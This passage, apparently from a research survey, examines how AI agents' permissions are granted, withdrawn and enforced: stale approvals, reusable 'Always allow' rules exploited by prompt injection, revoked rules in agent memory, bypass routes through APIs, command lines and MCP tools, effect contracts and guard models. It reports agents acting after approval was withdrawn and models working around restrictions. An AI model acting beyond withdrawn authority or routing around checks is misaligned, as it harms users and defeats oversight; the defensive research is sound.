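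In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something changed. OpenClaw ran an approved script after somebody had rewritten its contents, and carried out a queued action after the policy had become stricter. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common these failures are. It suggests that checking whether an approval is recent isn't enough, because most of the approvals didn't cover the action's full effect even when they were given.

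### Does the agent notice a withdrawn approval?

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes themselves, with no gate to block unauthorized actions. Agents worked on 18 tasks with a system prompt that allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized effect.

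| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked the rest. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice. Letting models look up the status helped much less because most of them didn't do it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in only 12.

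In some software, even a model that would notice a change has no chance to respond to it. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause an action until a person approves it, but then executes it without checking whether anything has changed. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, LangChain applied all 28 writes whose basis had changed during the pause. With a commit-time gate added, none of the 28 went through.

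Ordinary benchmarks can fail to detect when agents act after permission is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change in three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Without a gate, agents made unauthorized changes in 13 of 15 runs, and the official scorer gave all 13 full credit because it checks only the final database.

An agent that is refused one action may still be able to continue the task another way. In a test with coding agents, the three strongest models tried to publish a finished bug fix after losing permission to release it to production. All 12 releases went ahead when nothing checked whether the permission was still valid. Adding that check stopped every release, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent published to a test site instead, which it had separate permission to do. Similarly, a grocery agent that can no longer place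 orders could leave the filled cart for the user to order.

The timing of the check matters too. In another test, one service held the approvals and a second held the records that the agent wanted to change:

| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Version of the record only | Change goes through | Change goes through |
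| Agent's software rereads both services | Refused | Change goes through |
| Single-use pass | Refused | Refused |

The approval service issues the pass for one exact change, if the approval is still live, and the other service uses it up in the same transaction as the change. The pass creates a short gap of its own. If the user withdraws the approval after the service has issued a pass lasting $\tau$ seconds, the pass still works until it expires. With each clock at most $\epsilon$ seconds off, the change can happen up to

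$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

seconds after the pass was issued. A ten-second pass therefore makes withdrawal up to about ten seconds late. A shorter one may expire before a busy system can use it. With sixteen processes working on separate records, passes lasting a tenth of a second were enough for about 96% of changes.

The gate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Computer-checked proofs show that every recorded change had a valid justification if all protected changes go through the gate, the policy lists every relevant fact, and the services supplying the evidence don't falsify it.

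### Version numbers for permissions

A monitor needs a simple way to tell whether an approval is still current. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a counter called an *authority epoch*, which advances whenever the agent's permissions change. Each approved action carries the number under which it received approval. If $v_a$ is that number and $v_{\text{now}}$ the current one, then

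$$v_a \neq v_{\text{now}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{refuse } a$$

In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. The system then lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the monitor refuses it. The order has to go through the whole approval process again, and nobody may change its epoch number to 42 instead.

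Shajari tested a small version of this with a simulated broker. After the agent lost some of its authority, the gateway refused an order approved under the earlier epoch and made no calls to the broker. An irrelevant change, to a dashboard's colour theme, didn't change the epoch, and the order stayed valid. The test passed the old order directly to the gateway rather than through a real queue. The broker didn't check the epoch itself, so an order could still go through if the agent's authority changed just after the gateway's check.

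A permission counter won't detect a new price in the cart. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) therefore describes grants that record two numbers, the version $v$ of the permission and the revision $\kappa$ of the object. In simplified form, the system accepts a grant $\theta$ only if both are current:

$$\text{accept}(\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; v_\theta = v_{\text{now}} \;\land\; \kappa_\theta = \kappa_{\text{now}}$$

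The grant also contains a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the action's details. The broker in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* likewise rechecks the grant, versions and current state when the action is committed.

In the grocery task, suppose the user approves the $47 order at 10:04, under permission version 7 and cart revision 3, and the agent reaches "Place order" at 10:06.

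| Between 10:04 and 10:06 | Permission version | Cart revision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant happens | 7 | 3 | Allow |
| The user withdraws permission to buy | 8 | 3 | Refuse |
| The user withdraws it, then grants it again | 9 | 3 | Refuse, and ask again |
| A price rises and the total becomes $52 | 7 | 4 | Refuse, although $52 is under the limit |

Choosing which changes count as a new revision takes care. If the shop advanced the revision whenever an advert changed, the agent might never be able to order. Santos-Grueiro's gate had a milder form of this problem. When an agent prepared two approved changes to the same record, the first change advanced the record's version and invalidated the approval for the second.

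The two numbers also belong to different parties, since the phone can keep the permission version but the shop controls the cart and records the order. A gate on the phone can refuse the tap at 10:06, but if the user withdraws permission after the tap and before the server records the order, the order still goes through. To prevent this, the shop would have to accept something like the single-use pass.

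Stopping the agent does not withdraw its authority, either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that a task can leave behind queued work, scheduled jobs and credentials passed to other programs, which may still take effect after the agent's process has ended. If the agent has set up a weekly repeat order, the deliveries continue after the user presses Stop. The paper ties everything a task creates to one root authorization with its own epoch. Retiring that epoch withdraws authority from everything that remains, and the system then has to account for each piece that was already under way.

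### Reusing an old "Always allow"

Many agents remember approvals so they don't have to ask again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight production coding agents in *When Consent Outlives Context* and found that four turn a user's approval into a reusable "allow" rule. The rules differ in breadth. Goose remembers the tool's name, Gemini CLI the main command, Codex the start of the command, and OpenCode the exact command.

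Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly permissions accumulate by tracking the share of later actions that would normally need approval but no longer did. The share was 100% for Goose after a single harmless task. It was 12% for Gemini CLI after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only about 12% after 64 tasks.

They then ran 508 prompt-injection attacks from AgentDojo on six models, using a reconstruction of these approval rules. An attack counted as successful only if it worked without a new request for approval:

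$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{no new request} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{no new request})$$

With no stored approvals, the success rate was zero by design, because every harmful action triggered a request. After 64 harmless tasks, it was 27.9% for GPT-4.1. The model attempted the harmful action only slightly more often than at the start (40.8% of cases, compared with 36.8%), but 99.5% of those attempts now went ahead without a request. The real increase in harm could be smaller, because a user with no stored approvals might still approve some requests.

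Matching approvals more finely greatly reduces attack success. The table gives the success rate after 64 harmless tasks for the four models that were clearly affected. Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 rarely attempted the harmful actions, so their rates stayed near zero throughout.

| Model | Approval covers the tool | The tool within a scope | The exact resource | A policy for the current task | Only the task in which the user gave it |
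|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |

Even when an action exactly matches one the user approved, some risk remains because the circumstances may have changed. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the real Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose in 55 cases where the approved action stayed the same but something it relied on, such as a program or file, had changed. Stored approvals raised the attack success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average. A standing approval for grocery orders to "Home" would have the same weakness if the saved address changed.

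Android's "Always allow" setting for screen automation resembles the first column of the table because it doesn't distinguish between tasks. Approvals that end with the task are safer, and AgentSentry, the phone system built by Cai and colleagues, withdraws permissions this way. But then the user has to approve the same grocery order every week. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many requests tire people and encourage them to grant broad approvals, which recreates the original problem.

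### Old rules in the agent's memory

Assistants that work with someone for months often keep notes in a separate memory system and look up the relevant ones for each task. When a fact changes, many of these systems mark the old version as invalid and keep it for the record. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether the mark has any effect, using five memory systems and nine models. In each of nine scenarios, the memory held a revoked rule that permitted something harmful and a newer rule that prohibited it. One revoked rule let a single reviewer approve a software release.

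Two system configurations returned the revoked rule along with its replacement: Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its expiry filter switched off. Both always ranked the revoked rule first, possibly because old rules tended to have more absolute wording. The agents received only the text of the two rules, without the mark or the dates, and took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

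| Defence | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Memory returns only rules not marked as revoked | 0% |

The instruction did little because nothing in the text showed which rule was outdated. More capable models didn't consistently do better, and rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, with no clear advantage for the largest. The scenario mattered more than capability. Agents took the harmful action in 12.9% of trials when the system prompt also prohibited it and in 81.0% when it didn't, though the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways.

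The filter works only if the memory system has marked the old rule, and often it hasn't. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text, as a user would in conversation, three of the systems didn't mark the old rule in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked it in four and Zep in six, but Zep didn't pass the mark on to applications, so they couldn't filter by it.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictory facts and withholds the older one. On mem0 it prevented all harmful actions even without marks, but on Zep it reduced them only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. An early version inferred which fact was newer from the order of the search results. On a system without dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, raising the rate of harmful actions from zero to 100%.

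The safest arrangement for the grocery agent is to keep the spending limit out of its memory, or at least not to rely on the copy there. If the agent's memory contains a $100 limit but the gate's record has $60, the agent could fill an $80 cart, but the gate would block the order.

### Knowing the rule and enforcing it

A correct gate can therefore block a misinformed agent's mistakes. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether a model can work out the current permissions and whether its mistakes take effect.

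Working out permissions is harder than it sounds because two households can have the same list of authorized users but need different changes when someone's access is withdrawn. Suppose the owner of a grocery account lets a partner use it, and the partner lets the agent use it. If the owner removes the partner, the agent loses its access too. But if the owner had also authorized the agent directly, the agent would keep its access.

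The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. With $N$ people and agents besides the owner, Choi and colleagues prove that at least

$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

different states can share the same present access and still lead to different decisions later. For five people and agents, that is 1,024. The proof starts with a chain in which the owner authorizes the first party, the first authorizes the second, and so on. Everyone in the chain already has access, so adding any of the $N(N-1)/2$ possible shortcuts, such as a direct grant from the owner to the third party, changes nothing for now. A shortcut begins to matter once every other grant to that party is gone. A monitor therefore has to keep track of where each permission came from.

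Models did well at this when given complete, exact records of the grants. Qwen3.6 answered 94 of 96 pairs of test cases correctly, and Gemma 4 answered 88. When the models kept their own notes as events arrived, Qwen3.6's score fell to 57 and Gemma 4's to 61. Bad notes were only part of the problem. In a set of cases about expiry, Gemma 4's notes passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but the model answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

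To test enforcement, they ran Qwen on 128 cases in each of two modes. Let $A = 1$ if the model proposes an action and $y = 1$ if the trusted record authorizes it. In the advisory mode, the software carries out whatever the model proposes. In the other, a hard gate consults the record first:

$$E_{\text{advisory}} = A, \qquad E_{\text{gate}} = A \cdot y$$

The model made eight unauthorized attempts in each mode, though not necessarily the same eight, because the modes were separate runs. The advisory software carried out all eight, while the hard gate blocked all eight. In both modes, the model got no pair of cases entirely right. The gate prevented the consequences of the model's mistakes but gave the model no better information, and it could block those attempts only because the trusted record was complete and up to date.

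### What carries over to screen-operating agents

Most of this evidence comes from agents that call tools or run commands. Zhang and colleagues tested coding agents and AgentDojo's tools, and Shajari tested simulated trades. The agents in the memory study and *ResidualAuth* made choices from text. Only Zou and colleagues ran a large test of agents operating web pages, and they studied instructions rather than permissions. Cai and colleagues withdrew permissions from a phone agent, but only in a single demonstration.

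Santos-Grueiro's set of 54 tasks included 18 synthetic browser tasks. In these, the model chose whether to go ahead based on a record it was given, without operating a page. Some records had a flag marking an approval or page element as no longer valid. Across the whole set, Qwen2.5-7B went ahead in 207 of 215 flagged cases. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only four flagged cases, but it also rejected all 54 valid cases.

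The success rates from tool-calling tests probably don't carry over to agents that operate screens, but the basic failures do. An approval the user has withdrawn is invalid whether the agent calls a function or taps a button. But the remedies are harder to apply to taps because of the semantic gap. A gate that misjudges what a tap will do may compare the right version numbers for the wrong action.

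### What no gate can know

A gate can act only on changes that somebody has recorded. If the user decides they no longer want the groceries but tells neither the assistant nor the shop, every version number still matches and the order goes through. An expiry time limits how long an unreported change can matter, and a question just before checkout gives the user a chance to mention it. Neither helps if the user has allowed the agent to order without asking.

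A gate also can't undo what has already happened. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee excludes information that has already left the system, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that a saved copy of a result can remain after access to its source is lost. The same applies to screenshots the agent has already sent to a remote model.

Sometimes an agent can't tell whether its action took effect. Zhou and Zhang note that if an acknowledgement is lost, a retry may repeat an operation that already succeeded. If the connection drops just after the agent taps "Place order", the shop may or may not have received the order. A single-use order number would let the shop recognize a second attempt as a duplicate. Without one, the agent has to check the order history before trying again.

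If the order did go through, the user can still cancel it, as long as the shop allows that. But cancelling is a new action that needs its own permission, so a user who has just withdrawn the agent's access to the shop will have to cancel the order themselves.

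## Other routes to the same effect

A gate that refuses the grocery order after the user withdraws permission works only if the order passes through it. A phone assistant that can only tap has few ways around such a gate, but many desktop agents can do more than click. They may use a command line, write and run scripts, or call an application's programming interface (API). They may also use a tool server, a program that offers agents ready-made functions, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent could share a file through any of these routes and bypass a check on the "Share" button.

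The routes overlap enough that *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) could give screen-only and command-line agents the same tasks and judge success by the same checks on the final state. Only the prompts restricted each agent to its own interface, which may be enough for a comparison but wouldn't stop an agent that ignored the prompt. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's models sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which is why the agent itself must be outside the trusted computing base.

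### Sharing one repository

The main example in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* is an agent that may give someone read access to one code repository. Suppose the repository is called "reports", the person is Dana, and a monitor checks the sharing dialog on the screen. The permission can still fail in several ways:

- A command changes the same access list through code that nobody connected to the monitor.
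- The agent gets approval in the dialog and then uses it with the API, which has different defaults. If the API gives write access unless a request says otherwise, Dana can now change the files.
- Between the approval and the change, the name "reports" comes to refer to another repository.
- The agent reads a confidential file through one interface and sends it to an outsider through another. The user has permitted both steps, but not the disclosure they add up to.

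The paper proposes a protocol that begins, before the agent runs, with a list of the routes to each lasting effect, such as a changed access list. Whoever compiles the list starts from these effects instead of from buttons. For each effect, they find the *sink*, the component that makes the effect permanent, and work backwards to every dialog, command, API call, script and MCP tool that can reach the sink.

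Software then checks the resulting map. Let $R$ be the listed routes, $K$ the set of enforcement points, and $u_r$ and $d_r$ the entry and sink of route $r$. The map passes if

$$\forall r \in R,\ \forall \pi : u_r \leadsto d_r,\quad \pi \cap K \neq \varnothing$$

where $\pi$ is a path through the map. In other words, if someone deleted the enforcement points, no listed entry could still reach its sink. Adding a command or changing a tool requires a new version of the list, and approvals issued under the old version stop working.

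Each request then goes through five steps:

1. **Translate.** A translator for that route turns the request into a common description with ten fields. They cover who is acting, the operation, the resource, the recipient, further details, the quantity, the purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the record affected and the sink. The translator has to write out any defaults, so the API request above would become "give Dana *write* access".
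2. **Decide.** A policy engine compares the description with the user's grant and with what the agent has already done.
3. **Issue a ticket.** If the policy allows the effect, a broker outside the agent issues a single-use ticket for that effect on that route.
4. **Recheck at commit.** The software beside the sink translates the request again and compares it with the ticket. It also checks that the grant and the repository are still current.
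5. **Return a receipt.** The sink records the change and confirms what it did.

The protocol reports success only when it has a valid receipt. If the connection fails after the sink may have acted, the protocol reports the outcome as *indeterminate*.

For screen-operating agents, much of the difficulty is in the first step, working out what a tap or click will do. The screen translator requires a known event handler and a completed form, so this work must be done before it runs. CSAgent's analysis of event handlers is one way to do it, and it also covers commands and tool calls.

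### The same decision, but separate tickets

If the dialog and the API would both give Dana read access to "reports", the policy should treat them alike. Otherwise an agent refused in the dialog could grant the same access through the API. The policy therefore receives only the ten-field description, which doesn't name the interface.

But a ticket from the dialog doesn't work on the API, even for an identical effect. If the agent tries, the software changes nothing and cancels the ticket, so it no longer works in the dialog either. The agent has to prepare the request again for the API.

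Binding the ticket to a route partly overlaps with the recheck at commit, which already compares the effects. The recheck would catch the API's write-access default, for example, if the API's translator worked properly. The binding helps when the translator misses a difference, or when the other route handles the request differently later. It also leaves a record that the agent tried to switch routes.

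Separate tickets could let an agent carry out the same request twice, once through each interface. To prevent this, all tickets for one request share an identifier, and the sink accepts that identifier only once. This works like the single-use order number described earlier, but across all interfaces, as long as the agent keeps the same identifier.

### When permitted steps add up to a disclosure

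The protocol handles the confidential file by recording what the agent has read. When the agent opens a protected document, the system returns a reference to the contents with a label such as "confidential". A later message lists the references it uses. If one is confidential and the recipient is outside the organization, the system adds the effect "disclose data", and the grant must allow both that effect and sending the message. The label persists across interfaces, so reading the file on the screen and sending it through an MCP tool gets the same decision as doing both through the API.

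This rule covers only data that moves by reference. An agent that reads the document on the screen could type what it remembers into a message, and no reference would connect the message to the document. The paper acknowledges that screenshots, the clipboard and shared files need separate rules.

Telling the model what it may disclose is no substitute for enforcing permissions. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether agents copy information they are allowed to see into calls to services that shouldn't receive it. Explicit policy wording reduced these disclosures, but not consistently across models.

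A monitor can do better by keeping a running total. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave an agent running Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted individually but the total amount disclosed was limited. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose. It never exceeded the limit with a guard that tracked the total, and that guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second agent, running Gemma 4, stayed within the limit even without a guard.

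Even a monitor that keeps a full record of a run misses some disclosures. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user has a confidential interview at the same time and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are permitted because both slots are free. But if the interview caused the difference, the choice of slot reveals something about it.

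To state the rule, let $x_t$ be the task in run $t$, $h_t$ the full calendar, $D(h_t)$ the free and busy times alone, and $o_t$ what the assistant offers. Any two runs $t$ and $t'$ must satisfy

$$x_t = x_{t'} \;\land\; D(h_t) = D(h_{t'}) \;\Rightarrow\; o_t = o_{t'}$$

A single run always satisfies this rule, because comparing it with itself shows no difference. So a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag any run, and it detects none of these violations. Schneider had already shown that halting monitors can't exactly enforce rules about information flow. The result above is stronger in one respect, because a better model or more detailed logs wouldn't help.

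In a test of nine models as judges, eight approved every step in all 30 cases when they examined the steps individually. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked a step in three cases, close to its rate on harmless controls. When the judges received both runs together, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 17 cases and the other eight models flagged all 30.

A deployed monitor rarely has a matching second run for comparison. Its operators can accept false alarms, or they can run the agent on paired test calendars and compare the results. They can also prevent the leak by giving the part of the system that writes the offer only the free and busy times. This resembles how Secure-CUA hides a review from the model that chooses the action, although withholding the calendar details is meant to protect a secret.

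### What 3,464 traces tested

The reference version of the cross-interface protocol covers 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document, cancelling a calendar event and granting access. Each can be produced through five interfaces (screen, command line, API, script and MCP), which makes 60 routes. The researchers generated 1,732 scenarios and ran each twice, once with direct calls and once with queued messages.

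| Scenario | Traces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted effect, through each interface | 960 | All committed |
| Forbidden effect, through each interface | 960 | All denied |
| Attempt to get around the screen through another interface | 768 | All denied |
| Ticket presented on the wrong route | 192 | All committed after a new preparation |
| State changed before the commit | 192 | All denied |
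| Request from an unlisted interface | 192 | All denied |
| Confidential read, then external send | 200 | Read committed, send denied |
| **Total** | **3,464** | **960 commits, 2,312 denials, 192 commits after re-preparation** |

The researchers also removed parts of the protocol to find out which scenarios depended on them. A guard on the screen alone gave the right result in 33.3% of scenarios. A shared policy for all five interfaces got 83.1% right, failing only on switched tickets, changed state and combined steps. The full protocol got every scenario right. The percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers included, so they don't estimate how often a real system would fail.

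Other tests introduced deliberate faults. The map checker rejected all 24 faulty maps, five of which had a path around the enforcement point. The translators rejected all 720 malformed requests, which lacked a field or named the wrong command, form or type of action. In 12 tests the sink acted but its receipt went missing, and the protocol correctly reported the outcome as indeterminate each time.

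These experiments tested a reference model rather than a deployed desktop, and no AI agent took part. The requests arrived already structured, so the translators never had to interpret a tap or parse an arbitrary command. The researchers also adapted the format to requests shaped like those of two public agent systems, but they didn't run either system. Their own code and traces are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

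### What happens if a route is missing

The paper's main theorem is that every protected effect admitted through the protocol had a valid grant at the time and passed the check on combined effects. The proof covers effects one at a time. An empty history breaks no rule, and each new effect must pass both checks against the complete history before being added to it. The theorem depends on nine premises.

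| Premise | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The list matches the routes in the real system | An unlisted route changes the repository's access without a check |
| The software that checks the map is correct | It accepts a map with a path around the enforcement point |
| Each translation captures the real effect | A translator omits the recipient, so a message to an outsider looks like an internal one |
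| Identity, permissions, state and time come from authoritative records | An outdated copy still links "reports" to the old repository |
| Labels follow data between interfaces | A confidential file loses its label before the agent sends it |
| The policy ignores which interface made the request | The agent can do through the dialog what the policy forbids through the API |
| The final check, the use of the ticket and the change are one indivisible operation | Two processes use the same ticket at once |
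| Each receipt matches the change it confirms | A genuine receipt for another change counts as proof |
| Nobody can forge or alter the protocol's records | An attacker substitutes another effect under an approved identifier |

The first premise is probably the hardest to establish. Suppose a software library can change the repository's access list directly, and nobody listed it. The map would still pass the check, because its formula holds for every listed route. The proof would still be valid but wouldn't cover the library. Neither the test with unlisted interfaces nor the faulty maps address this problem. In the test, the requests still went to the broker, which refused them. In the faulty maps, the bypasses were listed, so the checker could find them.

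Searching the source code can miss commands that a program adds while running. Receipts show which changes went through the sink's adapter, but not whether there is another route to the sink. The paper recommends using both kinds of evidence and issuing a new list whenever someone finds another route.

An ordinary terminal brings back the problem of agent-written scripts, each of which could be a new route to the same effect. The protocol doesn't analyze what arbitrary commands do, so a terminal would have to either offer only a fixed set of described operations or stay outside the protected system, with no access to the repository.

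The closer a check is to where an action takes effect, the fewer routes it has to cover. A grocery shop's app, website and API might all send orders to the same server, where one check could enforce the $60 limit for all of them. But the server belongs to the shop, so the user can't install a check there. The user can install CELLMATE's browser extension, but it covers only the website.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) likewise argues that checks must cover every way of producing an effect, not just one tool's name. It treats the model as hostile and keeps it out of the trusted computing base. Its guarantee relies instead on other parts, including the grant issuers, the software that verifies each action, the cryptographic keys and the sinks.

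Zheng and Yang's system also protects requests that pass through several components. In one example, a policy approves a payment to a merchant identified by a nickname. A compromised component then replaces the nickname with the attacker's account number and signs the result. The signature is valid and the operation is still a payment, so a ticket issued at that point would authorize paying the attacker. The system therefore requires a trusted directory to confirm that the account belongs to that nickname.

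In 2,560 simulated attacks, the complete system allowed no harmful effects, while the best version with some checks missing allowed them in 65.6% of cases. The full process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds. As with the cross-interface tests, these figures measure how the software handled a chosen set of faults, not how often real attacks would succeed.

### Granting effects instead of operations

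A common description of effects could also change what users approve. Permission to send email doesn't specify which email or to whom. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to send an expense summary to a manager, Alice. The user approves the policy "send this summary to Alice". But if the assistant's credential specifies only "may send mail", and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, the assistant could send the summary to someone else and still pass the check.

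They propose granting effects such as "disclose this summary to Alice" or "spend up to $50". For every call to a service, an *effect contract* lists everything the call could do, including effects on other people and services. If $\kappa(c)$ is that list for call $c$, and $C$ is the set of effects the user has granted, the basic rule is

$$\text{allow}(c) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(c) \subseteq C$$

A receipt in the user's files might contain the instruction "also copy finance-bob". If the assistant follows it, the contract for the new email includes a disclosure to Bob, which the user hasn't permitted, so the mail service refuses. The mail service doesn't need to detect the injection. Similarly, if the assistant chooses an online service to prepare the summary, the contract includes sending the receipts there, so the assistant would have to find a local method or ask for wider permission.

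For the grocery order, an effect contract could catch the pre-ticked free delivery trial that earlier checks missed. If the contract for the order request lists "start a subscription", the check blocks the request, because the user gave permission only to place an order.

Wei and Xiong prove that no effect outside $C$ can occur if two conditions hold. Every contract has to list at least the effects that actually occur, and every effect has to pass a check. With $E(c)$ for the actual effects, the proof is just

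$$E(c) \subseteq \kappa(c) \subseteq C$$

The first condition takes a lot of work to meet, because somebody has to write, sign and update a contract for every version of every service. In the proposed design, the service's operator or an authorized auditor signs it. In the grocery trial, the signer could be the same shop that ticked the box, and if its contract leaves out the subscription, the check will allow the order without any sign of a problem. When outsiders can't inspect how a service works, its contract has to rely on documentation and observed behaviour. The contract can err on the side of listing too much, but then the check will also refuse harmless calls.

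The second condition has the same problem of missed routes, since a single service without a check leaves one open. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, about 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. Many services are therefore still far from checking individual effects.

The design also needs a registry of contracts, a component that holds the user's credentials so that the agent never does, and a shared record of what the agent has spent. Without the shared record, two agents that are each allowed to place one order can together place two. The same problem can arise when someone splits a purchase into several tasks, each with its own $60 limit, unless the record also keeps a total for the user. Wei and Xiong haven't measured what these components would cost in a working system. They acknowledge that people won't follow the model if it makes agents too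 expensive for ordinary use.

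## Guard models and user confirmation

Suppose last week's $4 loaf is out of stock and the shop suggests an $11 one from an artisan bakery. The order would still cost less than $60, go to the right address and contain only groceries, so every written rule allows it. Some users would be happy with the substitute, but others would be annoyed. A rule against all substitutions would also stop the agent from buying a $4 alternative that almost anyone would accept.

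When no rule separates wanted actions from unwanted ones, either the user or a *guard model* has to judge each case. A guard model is a separate model that reviews the agent's proposed actions, such as the one in Chrome. In *SEAM* (2026), asking the acting model to reconsider just before it committed reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points.

Guard models and users both make mistakes, so their judgement should add to the written rules, not replace them. If a guard can block actions that the rules allow but can't approve any that they forbid, its mistakes about bread can't lead to a $600 order that breaks the rules.

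### Predicting what a tap will do

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the semantic gap by predicting the result of each tap. The system first screens the user's request and refuses openly harmful ones. Then, before each action, a model reads the screenshot and the proposed action, describes in words what will probably happen next, and labels the action safe or unsafe. The task ends at the first unsafe label. Each of these checks takes about 1.7 seconds.

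SeerGuard's evaluation used 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. Only 14 of the high-risk tasks were dangerous as worded. In the other 136, the danger didn't appear until the agent was working in the app, so screening only the requests achieved little.

Yu and colleagues report a combined score in which harmful completions count for 80% and needless refusals for 20%. Lower is better, and SeerGuard reduced the score from 0.347 to 0.135 for an agent running Qwen3-VL. They also give scores for other weightings, which makes it possible to work out the underlying rates:

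| Agent's model | High-risk tasks completed, no guard | With SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, no guard | With SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 43% | 13% | 42% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 46% | 16% | 93% | 69% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but the two stronger agents also completed far fewer harmless tasks.

The action check defined by Yu and colleagues would probably have trouble with the grocery order, because it receives the screen and the proposed action but not the user's request. It could predict that a tap will place an order, but it has no way to check whether the user wanted one. One of their training examples even labels a tap on a checkout button unsafe when the user's task is to buy a T-shirt. The model's predictions are also often wrong. It correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about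 the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people.

### A guard with a deadline

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) introduces a guard that takes the user's request into account. The guard has at most two billion parameters, so it can run on the phone without sending screenshots to another company.

A guard also has to intervene at the right time. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to a number in a WhatsApp message. The agent reads the number at step 2, selects the wrong recipient at step 6 and confirms the transfer at step 9. A guard that learns to treat opening the payment app as unsafe will block legitimate transfers too, while one that learns to react only to the final tap will miss earlier chances to stop the mistaken transfer.

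MobileGrail therefore gives each action two labels. *Unsafe* marks the action that commits the violation, which here is step 9. *Block* must come no earlier than step 6, the first action that doesn't follow from the request, and no later than step 9. In training, the model lost one point for blocking too early and two for missing the deadline, but it could block anywhere within those limits without penalty.

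The guard model receives screenshots from at most three earlier steps, so by step 6 it no longer has the WhatsApp message. It keeps a running record of what the user authorized, which instructions or actions conflict with that, and which operations the agent has completed. The record could also help it detect a second grocery order when the user asked for only one. In 35 pairs of test cases, the same action was authorized in one case and unauthorized in the other. The guard model classified both cases correctly in 22 pairs with the full record, but in only 7 without the part about authorization.

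In a test on 210 harmful runs and 210 matching harmless ones, MobileGrail intercepted 76.2% of violations, intervened too early in 5.2%, and blocked something in 15.7% of the harmless runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger model with longer instructions, intercepted 95.5% of violations and interrupted 7.6% of harmless runs, but it runs in the cloud.

Zhang and colleagues also used MobileGrail to guard a working agent during 110 tasks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, but partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, so the total fell only from 25 to 21. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because the agent can continue after a block.

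A compressed version with shorter reasoning took a median of 4.7 seconds per check on a phone processor and intercepted 71.4% of violations. Each check also adds to the delay between the screenshot and the tap.

### Setting a threshold from past cases

Some guards produce a risk score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the guard intervenes. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a limit on harm, then calculates the threshold from labelled examples.

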